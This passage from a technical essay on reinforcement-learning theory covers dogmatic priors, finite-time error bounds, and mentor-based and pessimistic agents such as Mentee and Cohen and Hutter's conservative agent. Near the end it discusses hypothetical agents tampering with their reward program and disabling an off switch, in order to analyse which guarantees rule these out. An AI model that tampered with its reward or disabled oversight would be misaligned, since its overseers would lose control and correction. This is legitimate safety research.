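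A modeler can sometimes make a definite claim about an agent's incentives without knowing its exact prior, as long as she knows which side of a threshold the agent is on. With the two levers and γ = 0.9, an agent has an incentive to try lever B only if it gives B more than a 1 in 7 chance of being the better one. In Cohen and colleagues' example, an agent that is more than 10/11 sure that action 1 never yields reward has no incentive to try it. With universal priors, she can make such claims only if she can rule out the dogmatic ones, since they can reverse almost any conclusion.

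A principled way to choose a "natural" prior would solve the problem, because modelers could assume that prior by default. Leike and Hutter discuss Markus Müller's 2010 attempt to find one. He considered the probability that one universal machine simulates another and looked for a stable distribution over machines that could serve as a neutral starting point, but no such distribution exists.

Another proposal requires that a short program can translate between the chosen language and a standard one, in both directions. This would exclude the indifference prior for long-lived agents, since one of its translators may need as many bits as there are steps in the agent's life. It is less effective against dogmatic priors. For ε = 0.01, Leike and Hutter's bound for one direction is only 7 bits. In the other direction, the bound depends mainly on the description lengths of the standard machine,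 ε and the favored policy, and a policy like "rest nine steps out of ten" has a very short description. The proposal also requires choosing a standard language, which raises the original question again.

Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a *relative* theory of intelligence because it depends on the choice of reference machine. A decade later, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, which Hutter co-authored, still takes a reference machine as given and acknowledges that one could choose it so that AIXI's prior is dogmatic. It mentions adding exploration as a remedy, for example through Thompson sampling. Such an agent overcomes a dogmatic prior only by trying actions it believes it should avoid, including those that really do lead into traps.

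## Why a guarantee in the limit says nothing about any finite time

Asymptotic optimality requires the value gap to vanish in the limit, but not to be small by any particular time. Leike notes that any finite number of steps is irrelevant to such criteria, so "the agent can be arbitrarily lazy". It follows from the definitions that an asymptotically optimal agent can do anything in its first million steps, and that if the environment class contains all computable environments, no agent can guarantee a small gap by any fixed time.

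### Any opening is allowed

Given a strongly asymptotically optimal policy π, geometric discounting, and any sequence of N actions, we can define a policy π′ that plays those N actions, then ignores the history so far and starts π as if at step 1.

Suppose the opening produces the history h in environment ν. What remains of ν after h is an environment in its own right, which we can call ν_h. Geometric discounting restarts at every step, so for any later history h′,

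$$V^{*}_{\nu}(hh')-V^{\pi'}_{\nu}(hh')\;=\;V^{*}_{\nu_h}(h')-V^{\pi}_{\nu_h}(h').$$

The left side is the gap of π′ in ν, and the right side is the gap of π in ν_h. If ν_h belongs to the class, the right side goes to zero, so the left side does too, and π′ is strongly asymptotically optimal. The argument also works for weak asymptotic optimality, because the opening adds at most N/n to the average gap after n steps.

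For every environment ν in the class and every finite history h, the class must therefore also contain ν_h, the environment that remains after h. The class of all computable environments meets this condition, since a program for ν_h can run ν with h stored in advance. The restart is necessary because π's guarantee covers only the histories that π itself produces, so π might act badly forever if given the full history. Geometric discounting simplifies the argument, but the conclusion also holds for weights of 1/(k(k+1)), because shifting them by N steps makes less and less difference over time.

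In the factory example, suppose one agent dumps its waste for a million steps and another treats its waste for the same period, and then both switch to Inq, the strongly asymptotically optimal agent that explores at random. Both agents are strongly asymptotically optimal, so strong asymptotic optimality doesn't require any particular action at step 500,000. If asymptotic optimality defines what an agent is incentivized to do, neither agent has an incentive to do anything in particular at that step.

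A record of the first million steps also cannot show whether an agent meets the criterion, because an agent with a terrible record may start running Inq, which meets it, at the next step, and one with a perfect record may choose the worst action from then on.

### No date works for every environment

No agent, even one designed without built-in wasted steps, can guarantee a small gap by a fixed step in all computable environments. For every policy π and every step T, there is a computable environment in which the gap at step T is at least 1 − 1/|A|, where |A| is the number of actions.

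In this environment, all rewards before step T are 0 and all observations are the same. At step T, one action leads to a reward of 1 at every step from then on, and every other action leads to 0 forever. The rewarded action is the one that π is least likely to take, given what it has done so far. Its probability is at most 1/|A|, so the value of π is at most 1/|A|, while the best policy has a value of 1. The gap is therefore at least 0.5 with two actions and 0.9 with ten, and it is 1 if π is deterministic.

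Only finitely many histories are possible before step T, so a program can store the winning action for each one in a table. This makes the environment computable even if the policy π is not. The argument therefore applies to Inq, whereas Lattimore and Hutter's proof about weak optimality applies only to computable policies.

This does not contradict Inq's optimality, because the gap is zero in this environment after step T. But how long the gap takes to become small can depend on the environment. Even at step one trillion, there is an environment where Inq's gap is at least 0.5. The same is true of newer agents such as Kim and Lee's AIQI, whose 2026 guarantee is also only that the gap eventually becomes small.

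Excluding traps does not produce a finite-time guarantee. Suppose the winning action gives a reward of 1 for 22 steps, the others give 0 for those steps, and every later reward is 0.5 whatever the agent does. With γ = 0.9, those 22 steps carry 90% of the weight, so with two actions the gap at step T is still at least 0.45. The environment is nevertheless recoverable, because nothing the agent did affects its rewards after the 22 steps.

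An environment can also repeat this test K times, which forces at least K steps with a gap of 0.45 or more. Since K can be any number, no single finite bound on the number of clearly suboptimal steps holds for all computable environments. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013) reach the same conclusion in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*.

### Counting errors in a finite class

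Such bounds exist for smaller classes. Sunehag and Hutter proved one for finite classes of deterministic environments in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) and tightened it slightly in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning* (2015).

Their agent picks the environment that promises the highest value among those consistent with its history, and follows the best policy for it. When an observation or reward contradicts that environment, the agent picks again from those that remain. If the class M contains the true environment, the gap exceeds ε on at most

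$$(|\mathcal{M}|-1)\cdot\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{1-\gamma}$$

steps, with values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For ten environments, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this is 9 × 23.03, or 207 steps in the agent's entire life.

The proof relies on the agent's optimism. Suppose its chosen environment correctly predicts the next 23 steps. The agent then receives the rewards it expected over those steps, and the total it expected was at least as high as the best achievable in the true environment. Only later rewards can fall short, and they carry less than a tenth of the total weight, so the gap is at most 0.1. A larger gap is possible only when a contradiction occurs within the next 23 steps. Each contradiction eliminates at least one environment and never the true one, so there are at most nine contradictions.

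The bound limits the number of bad steps but not when they occur. Suppose lever A always gives 0.5, and lever B gives either 0.8 forever or 0.8 until step one million and 0 from then on. The optimistic agent assumes B will give 0.8 forever and pulls it. If B instead drops to 0, the agent's gap with γ = 0.9 is above 0.01 on the 16 steps ending at step one million. The bound for ε = 0.01 is 46 steps, so the guarantee holds even though the errors come so late.

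In Sunehag and Hutter's bounds, entering a trap counts as only one error, as it does under PAC guarantees. With the trap and prize buttons, the optimistic agent assumes that pressing leads to the prize, so it presses immediately. Sunehag and Hutter warn that their bounds do not directly guarantee good performance. They suggest that an agent could first rule out every action that leads to disaster in some environment in its class, and then be optimistic about the rest. This agent would never press the button. But in Hutter's example with actions α and β, the rule excludes both, so the agent has to reconsider them.

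### Larger classes and random environments

The bound grows in proportion to the number of environments. For example, if each of 20 levers always gives 1 or always gives 0, there are 2^20 possible environments, about a million, and the bound is about 24 million steps. But a single failed pull rules out half of them. Sunehag and Hutter therefore also count *laws*, which are partial rules such as "lever 7 gives 1". Here 40 laws generate all the environments. The 20 laws that describe the true environment are never contradicted, so at most 20 can be, and the bound falls to 460 steps.

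Random environments are harder because a low reward may be bad luck, so it doesn't necessarily rule out an environment. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag's agent, Maximum Exploration Reinforcement Learning (MERL), keeps a list of plausible environments and finds the policy whose value differs most between them. If the difference is large, MERL follows that policy for roughly an effective horizon and compares its rewards with the predictions. It drops an environment once the accumulated errors are too large to plausibly be due to chance. If the difference is small, it follows the best policy for the first environment on its list.

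For N environments, Lattimore and colleagues prove a bound on MERL's number of bad steps that grows as N/(ε²(1 − γ)), up to logarithmic factors, with ε again on the scale from 0 to 1. The constants are large. With ten environments, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, their theorem guarantees with 95% probability that MERL has at most about 12 trillion bad steps. At a million steps per second, that many steps would take almost five months.

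MERL probably does much better than this in most cases, since the constants come from a worst-case proof. Lattimore and colleagues show that for some classes no algorithm can beat N/(ε²(1 − γ)) · ln(1/δ) by more than a constant factor, where δ is the permitted probability of failure. With the same numbers, that expression is about 30,000, so the true requirement could be far below 12 trillion, but the theorems don't show how far.

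MERL's bound also does not determine how MERL behaves while learning. Sunehag and Hutter describe a choice between an option worth between 0 and 0.3 and one worth between 0.7 and 0.8. An agent that seeks the greatest uncertainty tries the first option even though it cannot be the better one, while an optimistic agent does not. They conjecture that an optimistic agent can match MERL's bound, but prove this only for agents that maximize only the next reward. If the conjecture is right, two agents could have the same guarantee and still differ in whether they ever try the worse option.

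Some infinite classes have bounds too. Lattimore and colleagues measure the distance between two environments by the largest difference in value that any policy can have after any history. If finitely many environments are enough to come within ε of every member of the class, their number can replace N. No finite set is enough for the class of all computable environments. For each step T, that class contains an environment in which pressing a button at step T leads to a reward of 1 forever, and not pressing it leads to 0 forever. The distance between any two of these environments is 1, so no finite set comes close to them all.

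For a countable class of deterministic environments, Sunehag and Hutter's agent can gradually add environments from a numbered list. When only the next reward matters, the number of errors by step t is at most N(t) + C. The designer chooses N(t), which limits how fast the agent adds environments, and C is the number of steps before the agent adds the true environment. If N(t) is √t, the first term is only 1,000 at step one million. But if the true environment is number 10,000 on the list, the agent does not add it until about step 100 million. A faster schedule would add it sooner but allow more errors afterward. The agent usually cannot determine whether it has already added the true environment, so it cannot determine C.

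### Incentive claims with a deadline

People usually make claims about incentives to predict what a system will do while they are using it. A recommender might make ten million recommendations before its owner replaces it. By the first argument, it could be asymptotically optimal whether it tried to change its users' opinions with all of those recommendations or with none of them, so we can't use a definition based on the limit to predict which it will do.

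A bound on the number of errors can provide information that a guarantee in the limit does not. Suppose the factory agent is Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic agent, with γ = 0.9 and a class of ten deterministic environments that includes the true one. Dumping waste loses a reward of 1 on a step that carries a tenth of the total weight, so the agent's value is at least 0.1 below optimal whenever it dumps. With ε = 0.09, the bound implies that the agent dumps at most 216 times ever, which is a figure people downstream could use. The agent that explores in random bursts has no such bound.

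This claim has to name the algorithm, the class, the discount and the size of the error, and it depends on the assumption that one of the ten environments is the real one. The bound also has to be small compared with the system's lifetime. MERL's bound of 12 trillion steps would allow all ten million recommendations to be bad.

### Limits as idealizations

One defense of asymptotic standards is that other sciences use them too. Computer scientists judge algorithms by how their running time grows with the size of the input. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* argues that although absolute efficiency is the aim, "asymptotic efficiency is the game". Asymptotic definitions are loose enough that researchers can build on earlier results and prove things that do not depend on a particular implementation. The paper proposes an asymptotic standard for agents with limited computing power for similar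 reasons.

This is a good reply to the first argument taken alone. A statement about growth also allows any running time on all inputs below some size, and people still find it useful. But a statement about growth gives a rate. If sorting time grows as n log n, sorting a million items should take about 2,000 times as long as sorting a thousand, so a programmer can time the smaller job to estimate the larger one. Similarly, the share of heads in tosses of a fair coin converges to one half, and after 10,000 tosses it is within 0.01 of one half about 95% of the time. Asymptotic optimality gives no such rate, just as a proof that a program eventually halts doesn't show how long it will run.

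The idealization is reasonable when the class of environments is small and someone has proved a rate, as with the 20 levers. It can also be reasonable for Markov decision processes with a modest number of states, where known error bounds grow far more slowly than the number of possible environments. In both cases, the limit is a simplified description of what a good learner does after a time we can estimate.

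The second argument rules out any such rate for the class of all computable environments. A weaker guarantee is possible for most environments, weighted by a prior. If an agent is asymptotically optimal in mean, its expected gap averaged over the prior also goes to zero, so that average stays below 0.01 after some step. But the step depends on the prior, and Leike preferred asymptotic optimality to Bayes-optimality mainly because it does not require a prior.

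## Guarantees measured against a mentor instead of the optimum

An agent judged against the best possible policy has to try anything that might turn out to be best, so Cohen and colleagues propose a lower standard. They give the agent a mentor who can choose actions on its behalf, and require only that the agent eventually do at least as well as the mentor would. The mentor could be a person or an older program. It need not be good at the task, but users have to trust it to avoid the harms they fear from reckless exploration.

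### How Mentee decides when to ask

The agent Mentee normally follows the policy with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs, as AIXI does. It explores only by letting the mentor choose the action. It starts with a prior over all computable environments and another over a countable set of policies the mentor might be following. It updates its beliefs about the environment at every step, and its beliefs about the mentor only when the mentor acts.

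Mentee sets its chance of deferring almost as Inq, the strongly optimal agent that explores at random, sets its chance of exploring. For every length m, and for starting points up to m − 1 steps earlier, it estimates how much it would learn from m steps of mentorship. It measures this by how far its beliefs about the environment and the mentor would move. The probability of deferring is then

$$q_t=\sum_{m\ge 1}\;\sum_{k=0}^{\min(m-1,\,t)}\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}\,\min\Big\{1,\;\frac{\eta}{m}\,\mathrm{IG}_{m,k}\Big\},$$

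where IG_{m,k} is the expected information gain from m steps of mentorship starting k steps ago, and η is a constant that the designer picks. With η = 0.1, if Mentee expects to learn 2 bits from a single step starting now, that term contributes 1/2 × 0.2, or 10%.

Inq considers the most informative plans, however dangerous, whereas Mentee considers only what it would learn from the mentor's choices.

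### What the two theorems promise

Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the chance of deferring goes to zero and Mentee's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's:

$$q_t\to 0\qquad\text{and}\qquad \liminf_{t\to\infty}\big[V^{\text{Mentee}}_{\mu}(h_{<t})-V^{\text{mentor}}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\big]\ge 0.$$

These guarantees assume that the true environment μ is computable, that the mentor's actual policy is among the candidates, and that both priors have finite entropy. The result about value also requires a bounded horizon, as Inq's does. An agent could match the mentor trivially by always deferring, but this agent does so while deferring less and less often.

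The proof resembles the one for Inq. Mentee has only a finite amount to learn, so its chance of deferring to the mentor goes to zero and its predictions about both the mentor's policy and its own become accurate. If the mentor's policy were clearly better, Mentee would predict this and switch to it.

Both values in the theorem start from the history that Mentee has produced, so the trap problem returns. In the earlier example with the trap and prize buttons, suppose the mentor always works for a reward of 0.6. If Mentee gives the prize a probability of 0.6, it expects 0.64 from pressing, so it presses as soon as it acts for itself. In the trap environment, pressing reduces its value to 0.1. The mentor's value from inside the trap is also 0.1, so Mentee still satisfies the theorem. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only Mentee's exploration is safe, and that poor generalization could lead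 it to destruction while it exploits what it knows.

Watching the mentor avoid the button would not help, because Mentee's beliefs about the mentor are independent of its beliefs about the environment. No matter how often the mentor declines to press the button, Mentee learns about the mentor's habits but not about the button.

### Mentee in a grid with traps

Cohen and colleagues tested an approximate version of Mentee in the 10 × 10 grid where Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq explored until they fell into traps. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee modeled the mentor as choosing uniformly in each cell from some nonempty set of the four directions. That gives 15 possibilities per cell and 15^100 possible policies, but Mentee could treat each cell separately.

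Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than the three asymptotically optimal agents and more than its mentor. It deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of steps, give or take 2.5 percentage points. Its probability of deferring declined slowly, and when the mentor led Mentee away from a reward dispenser, its approximate planner was slow to bring it back.

The experiment shows that Mentee can surpass a weak mentor, which the theorem allows but doesn't guarantee. It is less informative as a comparison with the other agents, because none of them had a mentor who knew where the traps were. Mentee also benefited from a prior that gave each unknown cell a 1/4 chance of containing a trap. The expected reward for entering such a cell was therefore about −7.3 on the first step alone, which gave Mentee good reason to avoid unknown cells when it chose its own actions. With a more optimistic prior, it might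 have walked into a trap.

### When the advisor's choices are evidence

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, had already proved a stronger guarantee for a much smaller class of environments. Her agent considers finitely many hypotheses, each combining a Markov decision process with a policy for the advisor. The processes have finitely many states and actions. In every hypothesis, the advisor never takes an action that destroys long-run value, and in each state it takes a long-run optimal action with probability above some ε.

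The agent divides time into intervals. At the start of each interval, it draws a hypothesis from its beliefs and tries to follow the best policy for that hypothesis. It drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold. Before taking an action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action in the current state under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe whichever of them is true. Otherwise, the agent delegates to the advisor.

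In the button example, an advisor in the trap environment never presses, while one in the prize environment presses with probability above ε. When the agent draws the prize hypothesis, it wants to press, but it hasn't ruled out the trap hypothesis, so it delegates. With ε = 0.05, the probability that an advisor in the prize environment never presses in 100 delegations is less than 0.6%. If the advisor hasn't pressed by then, the agent, unlike Mentee, can be fairly sure that the button is a trap without having touched it.

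Kosoy measures regret against the optimal policy from the initial state, so entering a trap counts as a loss. Once the discount factor γ is close enough to 1, her bound on regret, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, shrinks in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4), while the number of delegations grows roughly as (1 − γ)^(−1/4). Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999999 makes the horizon 10,000 times as long, cuts the regret bound to a tenth, and allows about ten times as many delegations. The bound on total regret therefore grows with the horizon, but more slowly than the horizon itself, although Cohen and colleagues summarize the result as "finite regret".

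The agent can become much better than its advisor. In a bandit problem, where no action is a trap, even an advisor who picks levers at random meets the conditions. Always delegating to that advisor would give high regret, so the agent has to learn which of the safe actions are best. But the designer has to set the interval length and the threshold for a particular γ. The guarantee therefore applies to a series of agents with longer and longer horizons, whereas asymptotic optimality describes a single agent over time.

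### Planning for the worst plausible world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) later addressed the danger that Mentee leaves open, that the agent's own plans may be reckless. It describes an agent that ranks its world-models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total probability exceeds β. The agent then picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models. With β = 0.95, it presses the button only if it gives the prize environment a probability above 0.95. For a Bayes-optimal agent, the threshold is 5/9.

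Such an agent would rarely explore, so it also has a mentor. At each step it samples a world-model and a mentor policy from its beliefs and calculates the value that policy would achieve in that world. It defers to the mentor if that value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if every plan has a worst-case value of zero. Assuming that true rewards never fall below some positive level, Cohen and Hutter prove the same two limits as for Mentee.

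They also prove a safety result that covers the agent's whole lifetime. Let E be any event that a program can recognize from the history and the latest action within certain limits on time and memory. If the agent's class of models includes everything computable within suitable limits, then

$$\Pr\big[\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ for the first time by its own action}\big]\;\ge\;1-\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}.$$

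Here μ_E is a model that agrees with the true environment until E happens and gives a reward of 0 forever afterward, and w(μ_E) is its prior weight. Before E happens, no observation can distinguish μ_E from the true environment. If β is high enough, μ_E stays among the models the agent considers, and any plan that starts by causing E has a worst-case value of 0. The agent then prefers some other plan or asks the mentor.

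This reverses the construction in the destruction theorem, where an asymptotically optimal agent had to take seriously a world in which one more attempt led to heaven. The pessimistic agent instead takes seriously a world in which the first attempt leads to a reward of zero forever. Nobody has to specify E, so the result also covers catastrophes the designers have not thought of.

However, the required pessimism may be extreme. If μ_E has a prior weight of one in a million, keeping the risk below 1% requires β to be at least 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long time first, which would raise the weight of the true environment and, with it, the weight of μ_E. The theorem applies equally to beneficial events, so an agent this cautious would also be reluctant to cure a disease for the first time.

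### Recent successors

Both reward guarantees compare the agent with its mentor from whatever state the agent has reached. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, object that this does not penalize catastrophic errors. They instead start the agent and the mentor in the same state, let each run separately for T steps, and compare their total rewards. If the mentor reaches heaven and the agent reaches hell, the agent's regret is T − 1.

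Plaut and colleagues study a Markov decision process that may have infinitely many states, with no resets and no assumption that mistakes are reversible. To handle states the agent has never seen, they assume that the mentor's action in one state has nearly the same consequences as the right action in a nearby state. The agent predicts the mentor's action and looks for the nearest state in which it has asked for help and the mentor took that action. If that state is too far away, the agent asks for help again. Otherwise, it follows its prediction, with occasional random queries to keep learning.

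For states described by n numbers, both the regret and the number of queries grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Average regret per step therefore goes to zero, and the agent asks for help less and less often. But with n = 10, the average shrinks only as T^(−1/22), which takes 10^22 steps to reach 0.1, ignoring constants. Plaut and colleagues accept that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It also needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, which remains a major open problem.

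Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) return to general environments and allow several mentors. Their agent follows the best policy for its Bayesian beliefs, but at random times, less and less often, it follows one of the mentors for a while. Its models can include negative rewards, and if the highest value it expects from any policy falls to −1 or below, it hands over control until its confidence recovers. The aim is for the agent to learn good strategies from the mentors without doing anything that all of them would avoid.

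### Mentors or Bayes-optimality?

Cohen and colleagues conclude that artificial agents may need a better theory of "parenting". One of them announced the paper on the Alignment Forum in a post titled *curiosity killed the cat and the asymptotically optimal*. In response, Wei Dai, a longtime contributor, asked why the conclusion wasn't simply to use Bayes-optimality instead of asymptotic optimality, since the paper accepts that AIXI may reasonably stop exploring.

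The author replied that the simplest version of parenting already includes a Bayes-optimal agent. Such an agent handles the trade-off between learning and staying safe less badly than an asymptotically optimal one, but how much it explores depends on its prior, so it isn't guaranteed to balance the two well. If parents are available to steer the agent toward situations where the trade-off is milder, it makes sense to use them.

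Another commenter objected that the theorem covers agents that must do well in any possible universe, including ones where the laws of physics change tomorrow. People know this won't happen, the commenter argued, so they can do well without exploring so exhaustively. The author answered that people are only "pretty sure" about physics, and that under more realistic uncertainty we must either forgo some knowledge or risk destroying ourselves.

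Rohin Shah, who summarized the paper for his *Alignment Newsletter*, agreed that an agent needs a mentor who already satisfies a safety constraint in order to explore without ever violating it. But he thought some exploration could be safe. He gave the example of trying new foods, which he does without knowing whether he will like them but confident that they won't poison him. An agent with a good model of the world could explore where it is uncertain about the reward but confident that nothing permanent will go wrong.

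Shah's proposal works if the agent's confidence is justified, but that confidence has to come from somewhere. A diner can rely on what other people have already eaten, which is like having a mentor. Wei Dai's question also loses some force because Mentee uses Bayes-optimal planning whenever it acts for itself. The disagreement is mostly about whether a designer should trust the prior alone, and given the harm dogmatic priors can do, the author has the better argument.

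Another commenter asked for guarantees weaker than weak asymptotic optimality that do not reduce to maximizing expected utility. The author had no good answer beyond the theorem about matching a mentor. The commenter suggested comparing the agent with the best of a limited set of algorithms, such as those too simple to encode the ideal policy from the start, but could not find a set that worked.

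### Incentives above the mentor's level

Suppose an agent has an incentive to do X if any agent whose performance comes to match its mentor's must do X in the limit. In the two-button example, an agent whose mentor always works then has no incentive to press. The agent no longer has to test whether pressing leads to heaven, because it only has to try what its mentor might try, and this mentor would never press.

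The definition still gives the agent no incentive to avoid the trap if we compare values from the agent's current history. Plaut and colleagues fix this by counting regret from the start, since an agent in the trap falls behind a mentor who keeps working by 0.5 per step. Mentee and the pessimistic agent, though, have to match the mentor only in the limit, so they could waste any number of steps first and still meet the requirement.

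A larger difficulty is that the guarantee only requires an agent to do at least as well as the mentor. Suppose a warehouse robot's mentor earns a reward of 0.6 by sorting boxes. One robot sorts forever, another learns to carry boxes for a reward of 1, and a third gets 1 by tampering with the program that computes its reward. All three meet the guarantee, so under this definition none of them has an incentive to tamper or to refrain from tampering.

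To predict what an agent does above the floor, we have to know how it chooses. Mentee tampers if its beliefs make tampering look best. Plaut and colleagues' agent never observes rewards and only tries to predict what the mentor would do, so it has no reason to tamper unless the mentor tampers. The pessimistic agent will probably not be the first to tamper if β is high enough.

For that agent, Cohen and Hutter prove a corollary about incentives. They call an event *possibly instrumentally useful* if some plan that causes it could have positive value by the agent's own measure. With the same high probability as before, no unprecedented event of the kind covered by their theorem is possibly instrumentally useful. For example, if nobody has ever disabled the agent's off switch, no plan that disables it could have positive value by the agent's measure. This is an optimal-policy claim about the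 worst-case value that the agent maximizes, and it applies throughout the agent's life. But it stops covering an event once that event has happened, for example if the mentor disables the switch during maintenance.

Pessimism doesn't make the agent a copy of its mentor, either. In another of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads earns 1 while tails earns 1/2. However high β is, the agent's long-run share of heads stays above one half. An observer testing for a bias toward heads will eventually become 99% sure that the choices don't come from a fair coin, which would probably never happen if the mentor made every choice.

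This seems to conflict with the theorem about unprecedented events, since the observer's certainty is such an event and a program can check for it. The two results are compatible only if, when β is high enough, the mentor usually makes the choice that finally convinces the observer. The agent picks heads often enough to bring the evidence close to the threshold, and one of the mentor's ordinary coin flips then pushes it over. A designer who relies on the theorem therefore has to trust the mentor in situations the agent has created, including ones the mentor would rarely have reached alone.
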